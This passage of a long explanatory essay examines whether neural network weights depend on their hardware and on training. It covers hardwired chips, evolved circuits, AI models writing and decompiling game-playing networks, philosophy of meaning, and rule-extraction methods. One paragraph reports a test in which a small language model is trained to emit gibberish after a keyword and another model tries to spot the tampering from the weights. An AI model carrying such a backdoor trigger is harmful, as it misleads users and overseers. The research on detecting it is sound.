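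Storing weights in 16 bits doesn't by itself make machines produce different outputs. Yuan and colleagues proposed keeping the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. When Cooper and colleagues tested this on their three GPUs, the share of problems on which the GPUs produced different texts fell from between 31% and 100% to at most about 0.5%, so most of the differences had come from rounding during the calculation.

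Some systems use far fewer than 16 bits per weight. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, describes the weights on its first chip as "aggressively quantized, combining 3-bit and 6-bit parameters" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). Three bits can distinguish eight values and six bits 64, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. At three bits each, the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 3 gigabytes instead of 16.

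### One model fixed in a chip

The Taalas HC1 chip has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits and runs nothing else, whereas a GPU can run any model whose weights it loads from memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator and gives the manufacturer's figure of 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Taalas also claims, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), that it runs about ten times faster than a chip from its competitor Cerebras, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Users can still change how much text the model takes into account and adjust its behaviour with small additional grids of weights.

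The chip is useless without these particular weights, but the weights can run on any computer with enough memory. Meta released the model in July 2024, before Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. Wiring the weights into silicon changed the speed and the cost, and the rounding changed some of the outputs, but what the model had learned still didn't depend on the physics of the chip.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

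Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by loading a list of bits. He searched for settings that would make a corner of 10 by 10 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits, tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used artificial evolution rather than neural network training, but the two searches have the same basic structure. He started from 50 random settings, scored each by running it on the real chip, and made the next generation from the better ones with random changes. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

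An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but the chip had none. Its cells react in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to time. Thompson fixed cells at constant values one after another to see which mattered, and found the circuit used only 32. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. He suspected they acted through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic interference between neighbouring cells.

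The circuit also worked only within the range of temperatures it had evolved in, about 26 to 36 °C. Its output began to flicker at 23.5 °C and at 43 °C. When Thompson loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit's score dropped by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored its perfect score. Later tests found that the circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type.

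Anyone can copy the 1,800 bits exactly, but in this case they aren't everything the system learned. The search also made use of delays and couplings in one patch of silicon, which the bits don't encode.

### Weights that work on only one device

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a system that learns to use the unknown peculiarities of its own hardware, which makes its weights useless on any other device. He called this kind of computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, since the knowledge survives as long as someone keeps a copy. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation, but this is a conjecture about future systems.

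A milder problem already affects analogue networks in practice. These networks represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages instead of digits. In one common design, each weight is the conductance of a tiny component, or how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage to the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, which performs the multiplication, and currents that meet in a wire add up. This can save a great deal of energy. But no two components are exactly alike. According to Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, nobody can simply train such a network once and copy its weights from one device to the next, and even on a single device the weights may drift and need recalibration. Several of these authors work for a maker of analogue computers, so they have little reason to exaggerate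 the difficulty.

*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) puts numbers on the loss. It describes a circuit design that can learn on the chip, and tests what happens when weights trained in software go into circuits whose transistors switch on at slightly different voltages:

| Typical mismatch between transistors | Test accuracy with copied weights |
|---|---|
| 1.3 millivolts | 93.3% |
| 3 millivolts | 86.7% (median of ten circuits) |
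| 5 millivolts | 76.7% (median of ten circuits) |

The four worst circuits scored between 53% and 63%, and further training on their own hardware raised them to between 88% and 96%. Each of these circuits then had its own list of weights, adjusted to its own faults.

Networks that compute with light have a similar problem. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) notes that weights trained in simulation can perform worse when the real device differs from the simulated one. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) calls this difference the "analog gap" and describes the same solution, training on the physical device so that the network adjusts to its defects.

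### What a record of a physical network would need

Besides the intended weights, someone copying a network like this would have to record the actual strength of every connection, the response of every component, the interference between neighbouring components, the temperature and the supply voltage. They would also have to record the date, because components drift. The list would be longer still for Thompson's circuit. He remarks that designing it on paper would have meant solving equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Neither a later digital simulation of the circuit's logic nor a version built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

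Even the weights are hard to read. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) estimates them from the chip's output voltages, once assuming perfect multiplication and once using a model that allows for interference and voltage loss along the wires. The recorded weights therefore depend partly on what the person recording them assumes about the chip.

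A voltage can also take any value within its range, so a finite number of digits generally only approximates it. In theory, a machine that used infinitely precise numbers could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But Ulmann and colleagues point out that such a machine has exactly the power of an ordinary computer once it has to work despite arbitrarily small disturbances. Real circuits are noisy. If noise blurs a one-volt signal by a thousandth of a volt, the circuit can reliably distinguish only about a thousand levels, and ten bits are enough to record which one it is in. More digits would describe fluctuations that the circuit can't use.

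Kleiner finds an ambiguity in Hinton's idea of mortal computation. It could mean an ordinary computation whose details nobody outside the device knows, or one that no ordinary computer can do. The result about noise favours the first reading for any device that works reliably. A sufficiently detailed simulation could then do what the device does, within the device's own margin of error, although it might be far too slow or too expensive to be worth building. It might also fail to repeat a particular run, because a tiny error in the record can make the copy diverge if the system amplifies small differences, as a language model does when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely.

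### Why digital networks can move

Digital networks can move between machines because engineers designed the hardware to make that possible. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output is normally either fully high or fully low. Two gates with slightly different transistors therefore normally give the same output. Designers also restrict how gates connect and when they switch, so that each has time to settle. Each processor has an instruction set, a published list of the operations it guarantees to carry out, which Kleiner describes as the boundary between software and hardware. The floating-point standard similarly specifies how results are rounded. Nvidia hasn't specified the rounding in its matrix hardware, so copies of the same network can give different results there.

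Digital networks are independent of their hardware because engineers made them so, and learning systems in general need not be. A search that scores only results will use any physical effect that improves the score, including stray couplings and the temperature of the room. Thompson's search used a real chip directly, without the usual design rules, and found an unusually small circuit that depended on its position on the chip.

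A learning procedure can favour hardware-independent programs if its scoring rewards them. Thompson planned to test every candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He expected this to produce circuits that would run on any chip of the type, but warned that it might not, because no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions.

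## Whether the program had to come from training

A copied network runs without repeating the training that produced its weights. So perhaps training was only one way to get those weights, and someone who knew enough could have written them down directly. A language model has now done this for small networks that play simple games. The one published attempt for handwritten digits went much worse, apparently because no one can state the rules for recognising a digit.

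### Training as a search

Training is a search through possible lists of weights. In the XOR network with one wrong weight, −1.5 instead of −2, each step halves the weight's distance from −2. The first step took it to −1.75, and after ten steps it is about −1.9995. Starting from −2.5, ten steps would have ended near −2.0005. Both resulting lists of weights compute XOR almost perfectly. Once the search stops, we can discard the measured errors, the earlier versions and the training examples, because the forward pass uses none of them.

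Game-playing networks are usually trained by reinforcement learning, without right answers to imitate. The network plays, and the training program changes the weights so that moves followed by reward become more likely. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard method, limits how far each update can shift the network's choices. One training run may take hundreds of millions of moves.

Many different lists of weights would work. Swapping the XOR network's hidden units didn't change its outputs, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that have no effect, such as adding the same constant to every score before a softmax. Someone writing weights by hand therefore doesn't have to find the exact list that training would have found. But useless lists vastly outnumber useful ones. A network with 20,486 weights of 32 bits each has 2^655,552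 possible settings, a number with about 197,000 digits, so guessing is hopeless. Training uses errors or rewards to guide the search. Someone writing the weights by hand would have to get that guidance from understanding the task.

### The old view that nobody could write weights

Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone could write a neural network's weights by hand. According to Steele's account of their 1988 epilogue in *Reading Made-Up Minds*, they argued that any computer can acquire behaviour by learning, but only with neural networks does programming by hand seem unthinkable. The weights look meaningless, so training looks like the only way to program them. Steele thinks people can come to understand weights, but agrees that writing them is different and sees no sign that anyone will ever do it by hand.

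The program in a very small network never strictly had to come from training, since Goodfellow and colleagues set the nine XOR weights by hand. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, lists more ambitious cases. In 1994 Towell and Shavlik turned sets of logical rules into a network's layout and starting weights. Omlin and Giles (1996) programmed finite-state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed set of states, into networks. Tracr, a 2023 tool, compiles programs in a special language into transformer weights. A tiny network with written weights can even run Conway's Game of Life exactly, which networks of that size rarely learn to do through training.

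In all these cases, a person or a mechanical compiler started from rules in a formal language. Nobody had turned a general description of a task into thousands of working weights.

### The Breakout network

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could do this. Their best-known test used a miniature version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The network reads a board of 10 by 10 cells, with six yes-or-no entries per cell for different kinds of object, giving 600 inputs. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and six outputs, one for each possible action. Including biases, it has 19,232 + 1,056 + 198 = 20,486 weights, all initially zero.

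Astra had the game's rules and source code and had to supply the weights in a single reply. It had no tools, so it could not run code, train the network or watch it play. The network with Astra's weights scored 517 points on average. The MIT group had trained a network of the same architecture with PPO for 500 million steps, and it scored 25.

The next day, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to repeat the work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they report that Astra wrote Breakout networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, but in five of nine runs it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced no weights.

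Astra might have been recalling a Breakout network from its training data. To check, Goworek and colleagues invented two variants of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. The network for standard Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, while Astra's new networks for the variants averaged 515 on both. This is good evidence that Astra worked from the source code it had been given.

### How the written network plays

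The network in the MIT post is mostly empty. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are not zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of the six track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. In outline, the network does this:

```
direction = way_the_ball_is_moving(board)
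landing   = column_where_it_comes_down(board, direction)
if landing is left of the paddle:    move left
if landing is right of the paddle:   move right
otherwise:                           stay
```

The bricks don't appear in the outline, because the network has no connection to them. A player who never misses the ball will break plenty of bricks without aiming.

Weighted sums can predict where the ball will land because exactly one cell of the board contains it. A unit's weight for each cell can be the number of the column where a ball in that cell would land. The weighted sum is then the landing column, since every other cell contributes zero. Astra's four units may divide up the calculation differently. The weights leading into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so a small difference in the inputs switches a unit fully on or fully off, much like an if-statement.

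Goworek and colleagues then asked whether someone could recover the plan from the network's weights. They gave the weights and the game's rules to Astra and Opus 5.5, in separate folders, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let both models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. The models took four and six minutes. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states in the test and averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

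Matching every move across tens of thousands of states isn't proof, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The two programs reflect the same interpretation of the network, which agrees with the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. A trained network would have had no original design to check against. The two models also derived programs from weaker networks, including one that scored about 1 point, and these programs matched the networks' moves in every tested state, including the bad moves.

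Decompiling a network seems to be easier than writing one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model whose own Breakout networks averaged about 31 points, translated Astra's network without a mismatch. These results are little evidence of how far such translation works on trained networks, because Astra's written network was a tidy program to begin with. The next section covers trained networks.

### How strong the evidence is

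The comparison with training is the weakest part of the MIT result. Here are the average scores from the Turing Institute's runs, next to the MIT group's PPO figures:

| Game | Astra's Python program | Astra's written weights | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 695.7 | 456.9 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 127.0 | 66.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | no result (technical failure) | 25.5 | 88.9 |

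A PPO score of 25 on Breakout is suspiciously low. Goworek and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Kong, Wu and Zhang reached about 679 with a tuned version of PPO. Their set-up may differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap makes it hard to believe that writing beats training at Breakout in general. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that even in the MIT group's own figures, the written networks scored lower than the longer PPO runs on Seaquest and, narrowly, on Asterix.

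In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the MIT group for releasing complete logs, but notes that each game had only one written network and that nobody had tried implementing the same strategy in ordinary code. The table includes that comparison, and the code does better. Maier considers compiling a hand-designed program into weights a useful skill, but no evidence of understanding trained weights.

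Some of the criticism concerns a different experiment, which has little bearing on whether training is necessary because it started from a trained model. Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose score on a mathematics test then rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal objects that the post treats this edit and the written game networks as one ability, although for the language model Astra could run Python and test the model on practice problems. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks the two should be treated separately. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) say in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit amounts to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction.

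In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a good human researcher could have done all of it. He says people already knew that a simple program can be turned into a network, and some had built one by hand. He compares writing weights to writing machine code directly, which is impressive, but a compiler would do the job better. His objection to the word "superhuman" is fair, but it counts against Minsky and Papert on whether weights must come from training. If people can write weights too, training is not the only way to produce them.

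The replication describes its results as preliminary. Most of them rest on one to five runs, and Astra and Opus 5.5, the models under test, wrote most of the code, which was not independently reviewed. Still, the central claim doesn't depend on small differences in score. A network that scores hundreds of points on a game invented that week plainly works, and it didn't get its weights from training on that game.

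### Rules to write down, or only examples

Breakout suits this method because its source code contains everything that matters about the game, but handwriting has no source code. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply, with no tools and no images. The three networks classified 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images correctly, about 50% on average. Guessing would get 10%. Training the same architecture on 60,000 images gives 96.7%, and a crude method that compares each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%.

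Astra's design was sensible enough. The first layer checked for ink in certain regions and for strokes and loops, and the second compared the results with several imagined versions of each digit. The network recognised between 74% and 86% of the 0s and 1s but at most 23% of the 9s. Astra did equally well when asked for a network for digits turned on their side, so it was not recalling an old network.

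The 82% method needs examples but no search. If it picks the average image with the smallest total squared pixel difference from the input, it is equivalent to a single-layer network. The weights for each digit are the 784 pixel values of that digit's average image, and the bias is minus half the sum of their squares. Someone could calculate these with a formula and type them in, with no random starting point or step-by-step improvement. Dropping the search therefore keeps most of the performance, while dropping the images as well reduced Astra's performance far more. On this task, the information in the examples was harder to replace than the search.

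Lehmann found the opposite situation in 20 unpublished puzzle games. The language models that wrote the weights could read each game's source code, while the training runs used only 15 to 30 starting positions per game. On new levels, the best of the written networks succeeded in 56% of attempts and the trained ones in at most 11%. When he included the new levels in the training data, the same architecture reached 90%, so good weights existed and training could find them. He presents the result as a comparison of access to information, which seems right, because the source code contained rules that the example levels didn't reveal.

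Ordinary Python programs did much better than either, at 97–100% for the four strongest models. In his experiments, a model's first network succeeded on at least half of its attempts at new levels only where the same model's first Python program did too. This fits what the Turing Institute team saw across model generations. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored 31.

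In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), a model had to rebuild the best written network for each of 13 algorithmic tasks and four language tasks from a description of at most 200 words. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were perfect, so for such tasks the weights hold hardly anything that 200 words can't convey. On TREC, a language task that involves sorting questions by type, a model working without a description sometimes wrote long lists of rules into as many as 207 million weights. A writer can apparently handle fuzzier tasks this way, but the program becomes much larger.

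Writing a program can also depend on earlier training. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an agent adds new abilities to an existing language model that someone trained at great expense. The agent's instructions forbid gradients and numerical fitting to the task's data, but allow it to use averages of the model's internal values, for instance to find out how the model represents a digit. The agent does not use answers to the task's examples to fit the weights.

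Astra is a trained network too. It saw no digit images in the experiment, so it must have learned in training that a 0 has a loop. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that such skills probably emerged only because the model had trained on earlier experiments by people. The Breakout network needed no training of its own because Astra had already learned to read rules, plan and calculate. A patient human engineer could have done the same work using what they had learned through education.

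### Traces that training leaves

Trained and written networks usually look different, even when they do similar jobs. A PPO-trained game network uses nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Astra's Breakout network uses 4% of its weights, with a typical size of 10. In the networks that the strongest models designed for Lehmann's games, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and nine-tenths of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Training would hardly ever stop on such exact values. In the XOR example, ten steps left the weight at −1.9995.

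Other traces show which inputs the network received during training. A weight affects the output only through its product with an input. If that input is zero in every example, changing the weight doesn't change the error, so the weight keeps its small random starting value. Goworek and colleagues used this to map which cells had been active in a game. The maps show the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man. They also trained a network on Whac-A-Mole, a game with nine holes, and found that after ten million steps it used only six of them. Astra located exactly those six by reading the raw weights.

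A similar trace of training exposed a tampered language model. The team trained two small models, one of them on text that included examples teaching it to produce gibberish after a certain keyword, and asked Astra to identify the tampered one from the weights alone. It succeeded in all ten runs. In the clean model, the weights for some rarely used symbols still looked freshly initialised, while in the tampered one training had changed them. Astra took these symbols for the keyword, but they probably came from the gibberish, and it never found the actual keyword.

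Training can also produce a narrower network. Lehmann redrew his games with different colours and shapes but the same rules. On levels they had trained on, one group of trained networks fell from 92% to 13%, while Astra's written networks lost about one percentage point. The written networks, however, are sensitive to small changes in their weights. Adding random noise of about a ten-millionth of the typical weight size to 18 of them cut their success from 51% to 31%, and further training with PPO soon ruined them. So writing a network isn't yet just an easier way to get what training produces.

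None of these traces proves where a network came from. A forger could fill the unused weights of a hand-written network with small random numbers, and this would not change how it plays wherever the inputs to those weights are always zero.

### Whether history matters to meaning

Two networks could have exactly the same weights even if training produced one set and a person typed the other. They would give the same output on every input, but several philosophers would say that their internal states may differ in meaning.

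The standard thought experiment comes from Donald Davidson's 1987 paper *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argues that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it can't mean what he meant by "house", because it never learned the word from contact with houses.

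Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories, usually called teleosemantic, that lead to similar verdicts for a different reason: what a state represents depends on what it is *for*. A heart is for pumping blood, not for making noise, because pumping is what helped earlier hearts get passed on. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan applies the same idea to inner states, and accepts that an accidental double of herself would have no beliefs. The main attraction of these theories is their account of error. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because the state that triggers the snap is for catching food.

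Dretske gives learning a larger role. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argues that learning can make an inner state control a movement *because* the state indicates something useful. This describes reinforcement learning fairly well. If a unit happens to respond to the ball's position, and responding to it brings points, training strengthens the unit's connections to the paddle. The unit then controls the paddle because it indicates where the ball is. On his view, a unit written by a programmer would be more like a fuel gauge, which indicates the level in the tank but has that function because of the people who installed it.

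Astra's network came from a plan and each unit had a purpose, so it isn't really a Swampman. The closer match would be a file of random numbers that happened to equal the trained list. The chance of that is one in a number with 197,000 digits. Both theories imply that the units of a network built from that file would represent nothing when it first runs.

The obvious reply is that the duplicate behaves identically. It makes the same moves, and forcing one of its units to zero has the same effect. Whatever happened before the file existed can only influence the next move through the numbers now in it. Someone who defines mental states by what they do, as functionalists in the philosophy of mind do, will therefore say that the duplicates share all their contents, and will treat Swampman as a reason to reject any theory that says otherwise. There is a little support for this in the Turing Institute's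 work. Without any information about the game, Opus 5.5 looked at the weights of Astra's network and correctly labelled the ball, its trail and the paddle. (It had surely read about Breakout, so the labels didn't come from the weights alone.)

Millikan and Dretske can accept every prediction. In their theories, a state's meaning explains why the state is there and what would count as its going wrong, and facts about present behaviour may not settle that. For example, the standard Breakout network scores 0.5 in the mirrored game. Its units could be wrong about where the ball will land, or right about some other quantity that happens to be useless in that game. The functionalist can answer that they are wrong, because the network plays well in the standard game and that is the natural setting for judging it. This answer works less well for the network written by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored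 about 1 point, because it plays no game well. We can call it a bad Breakout player only if we know that its writer was aiming at Breakout. The program extracted from it matches it move for move but contains nothing that marks the moves as mistakes.

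## Methods for turning a trained network into a readable program

Recovering a program from a trained network is harder than decompiling the Breakout network, because Astra wrote that network according to a plan. The oldest general methods avoid this difficulty by fitting a stand-in program to the network's outputs, without using its weights.

### A decision tree from a network's answers

Many early methods turned each hidden unit into a rule. This only works if single units stand for something definite, as Thrun pointed out in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, and in most trained networks they don't. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, ignores the units. It replaces the right answers in the training data with the network's answers, then grows a decision tree one question at a time.

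At each step, Trepan adds a question to the branch where it could most improve the tree's match to the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those for which the tree's output differs from the network's. If 40% of inputs reach a branch and the outputs differ for 5% of them, the branch scores 0.02. If only 10% reach another branch but the outputs differ for 40% of them, that branch scores 0.04, so Trepan adds the next question there.

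The questions have the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" For a heart patient, one question might be whether at least two of these are true: chest pain, high blood pressure, age over 60. An ordinary decision tree tests one condition at a time, so it would need several questions to express the same thing.

Querying the network also makes up for a shortage of training data. The heart disease data covers 303 patients, and after four even splits fewer than 20 remain on each branch, too few to choose the next question well. Trepan generates more patients and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each question. It draws each feature's value at random from the range in the training data, within the limits set by the questions already on that branch. But it draws the values separately, so some generated patients have combinations of features that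 no real patient would have.

A branch ends when the network gives nearly all its cases the same answer, and the experiments limited each tree to 15 questions. On four tasks, the trees averaged 9 to 12 questions and agreed with the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of unseen cases. They were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, its Trepan tree 81.8%, and a tree from a standard method 71.0%.

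The 85.7% agreement comes from a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of test cases and the tree on 87.6%. The answer is yes or no, so whenever they disagreed, one of them was right. On nearly 6% of cases, it was the tree. Those cases help the tree's predictions, but they are errors in its description of the network.

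Thrun wanted rules that are certain to hold for the network, and his method does use the weights. It tracks the range of values each unit can take. In the XOR network from the first section, suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1. Then h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, h2 between 0 and 0.1, and the output h1 − 2·h2 between 0.7 and 1.1. This proves the rule "for such inputs, the output is above 0.5" for infinitely many inputs at once. (The true range is 0.9 to 1. The method treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently, so it is overcautious and can miss correct rules.)

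Thrun applied the method to a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm, to find which joint positions keep the arm from hitting its table. Some rules were general. Under one, the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, which covers 17.1% of all positions. But the first 100 rules together covered only 47.8%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved and the rules describe boxes. He doubted that compact rules exist for every network and suggested that neural networks may be "their own best description".

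### A finite-state machine from a recurrent network

Trees and rules suit inputs of fixed size. For sequences of any length, researchers used recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, called the state vector, after each one. A natural readable counterpart is a finite-state machine, which moves between states as it reads symbols and accepts or rejects the sequence based on its final state. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs two states and switches between them only when it reads a 1.

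Giles, Omlin and others looked for such machines by grouping state vectors. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a 1996 version that divides the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals. This splits the space of state vectors into boxes, and each box becomes one state of the machine. Starting from the network's initial state vector, the procedure tries every symbol, notes which box the new state vector falls in, and continues from there.

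With two intervals per number, a network with 8 numbers has at most 256 boxes, but one with 50 numbers has about 10^15. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on modern networks, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states. Another version groups similar state vectors into clusters. The user must choose the number of clusters beforehand, and if it is too small, the method merges states that the network treats differently.

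Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It builds the machine from two kinds of question: whether a given string is accepted, and whether a proposed machine is right, with a counterexample if it isn't. For the even-ones language it would go like this:

1. The empty string is accepted and "1" is rejected, so these two strings must lead to different states.
2. "0" is accepted, like the empty string, so a 0 leaves the first state unchanged.
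3. "10" is rejected, like "1", and "11" is accepted, like the empty string. So in the second state a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the first.
4. Every state now has a move for every symbol, and L* proposes the two-state machine.

Running the network on a string answers L*'s first kind of question, whether the network accepts that string. The second kind, whether a proposed machine matches the network on every string, can only be answered approximately, because nobody can run the network on all strings. Weiss and colleagues keep a rough grouping of the network's state vectors, which starts as a single group, and compare the machine it implies with the one L* proposes. When the two machines disagree on a string, the researchers run the network on it to see which is wrong. If L*'s machine is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, they split one group in two.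 The search ends when the two machines agree, although both could still differ from the network.

On seven standard test languages, this method recovered the right machine in under two seconds each. It also exposed networks that had learned less than they seemed to. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search found that it wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". The search never produced a good machine for this network. After about three minutes, the extracted machine had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance.

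The search also found a string of unbalanced brackets that random testing missed. Another network wrongly accepted this string, even though it had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings.

### Why the results are stand-ins

A machine from L* may match a network on every string and still misdescribe how it works. For example, a network might count 1s modulo 4, using four kinds of internal state, and accept when the count is 0 or 2, which means it accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. L* always proposes the smallest machine that fits, so it returns the same two-state machine for this network as for one that really has two kinds of state. Trepan's trees have the same limitation.

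Such a program counts as a decompilation only if someone shows that its parts correspond to parts of the network. For the two-state machine, researchers could record the network's state vectors when the machine is in each state and check that the two sets differ consistently. They could then replace a vector from one set with one from the other partway through a string. If the machine describes how the network works, the final answer should flip. The four-way counter could fail this test because its vectors would form four groups instead of the two expected from the machine.

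### Modular addition, decoded by hand

The best-known network decoded to this standard adds numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. Nanda, Chan and colleagues described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data included about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so the network had to generalize to the rest.

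The network turned addition into rotation. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 o'clock is 300° and four hours is 120°. The network represents a number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then combine the angles A and B:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A * cos B - sin A * sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A * cos B + cos A * sin B
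```

For 10 and 4, the cosines are 0.5 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.866 and 0.866. The first line gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

The network has to output a score for every possible answer. The score for a candidate at angle C is cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C by another identity of the same kind. Candidate 2 gets 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the highest possible score. Candidate 3, at 90°, gets 0.866, and candidate 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, gets −1.

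The lead of 2 over 3 is only 0.13, and on a circle of 113 numbers neighbours would differ by about 0.0015. The network therefore does the same calculation at several speeds and adds up the scores. Suppose a second hand moves five hours for every hour of the first. On it, 2 and 3 are 150° apart, so 3 scores −0.866 there and 0 in total. The correct answer scores 1 on both hands, for a total of 2, and the best rival, 4, now gets only 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded used five such speeds, which they called key frequencies. As a program:

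```
def add(a, b):
    for c in range(113):
        score[c] = sum(cos(2*pi*k*(a + b - c)/113) for k in key_frequencies)
    return the c with the highest score
```

They found waves at these frequencies in the weights, but the strongest evidence came from interventions. When they removed only the key frequencies from the network's output scores, the network could no longer answer new pairs correctly. It did slightly better than before when they kept those frequencies and removed everything else. This indicates that the network was using the rotation method to get its answers, and that the rest of its output mostly added errors.

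The leftovers came from an earlier stage of training. At first the network memorised the answers to the training pairs and got nearly all others wrong. After a long period with no apparent change, its accuracy on new pairs rose steeply, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues ran their removal tests on saved copies from throughout training and found that the change was gradual. During the apparent standstill, the network relied more and more on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had memorised. Training penalised large weights throughout, and it is hard to memorise a table with small ones. In the last stage this penalty removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only then.

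Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms for this task. They called the one above the clock and the main alternative the pizza. A pizza network takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. For 1 and 3 o'clock, that point lies in the direction of 2, and doubling its angle gives 4, the sum. For 10 and 4 o'clock, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. A pizza network therefore gives weak scores for pairs that are nearly opposite and must compensate with other frequencies, whereas the clock's scores don't depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

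### Translating a transformer exactly

Decoding one small network by hand is a research project. Huang and colleagues automated much of the work for small transformers in the style of GPT-2. Their target language is a dialect of RASP, a small programming language that the team behind the L* method proposed in 2021. The dialect has four main operations:

- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions in the text.
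- `aggregate` turns the scores into shares with softmax and averages some value over the positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately.
- `project` turns a value into scores for the possible next symbols.

The first two reproduce an attention head, and the third reproduces the layer of units that follows.

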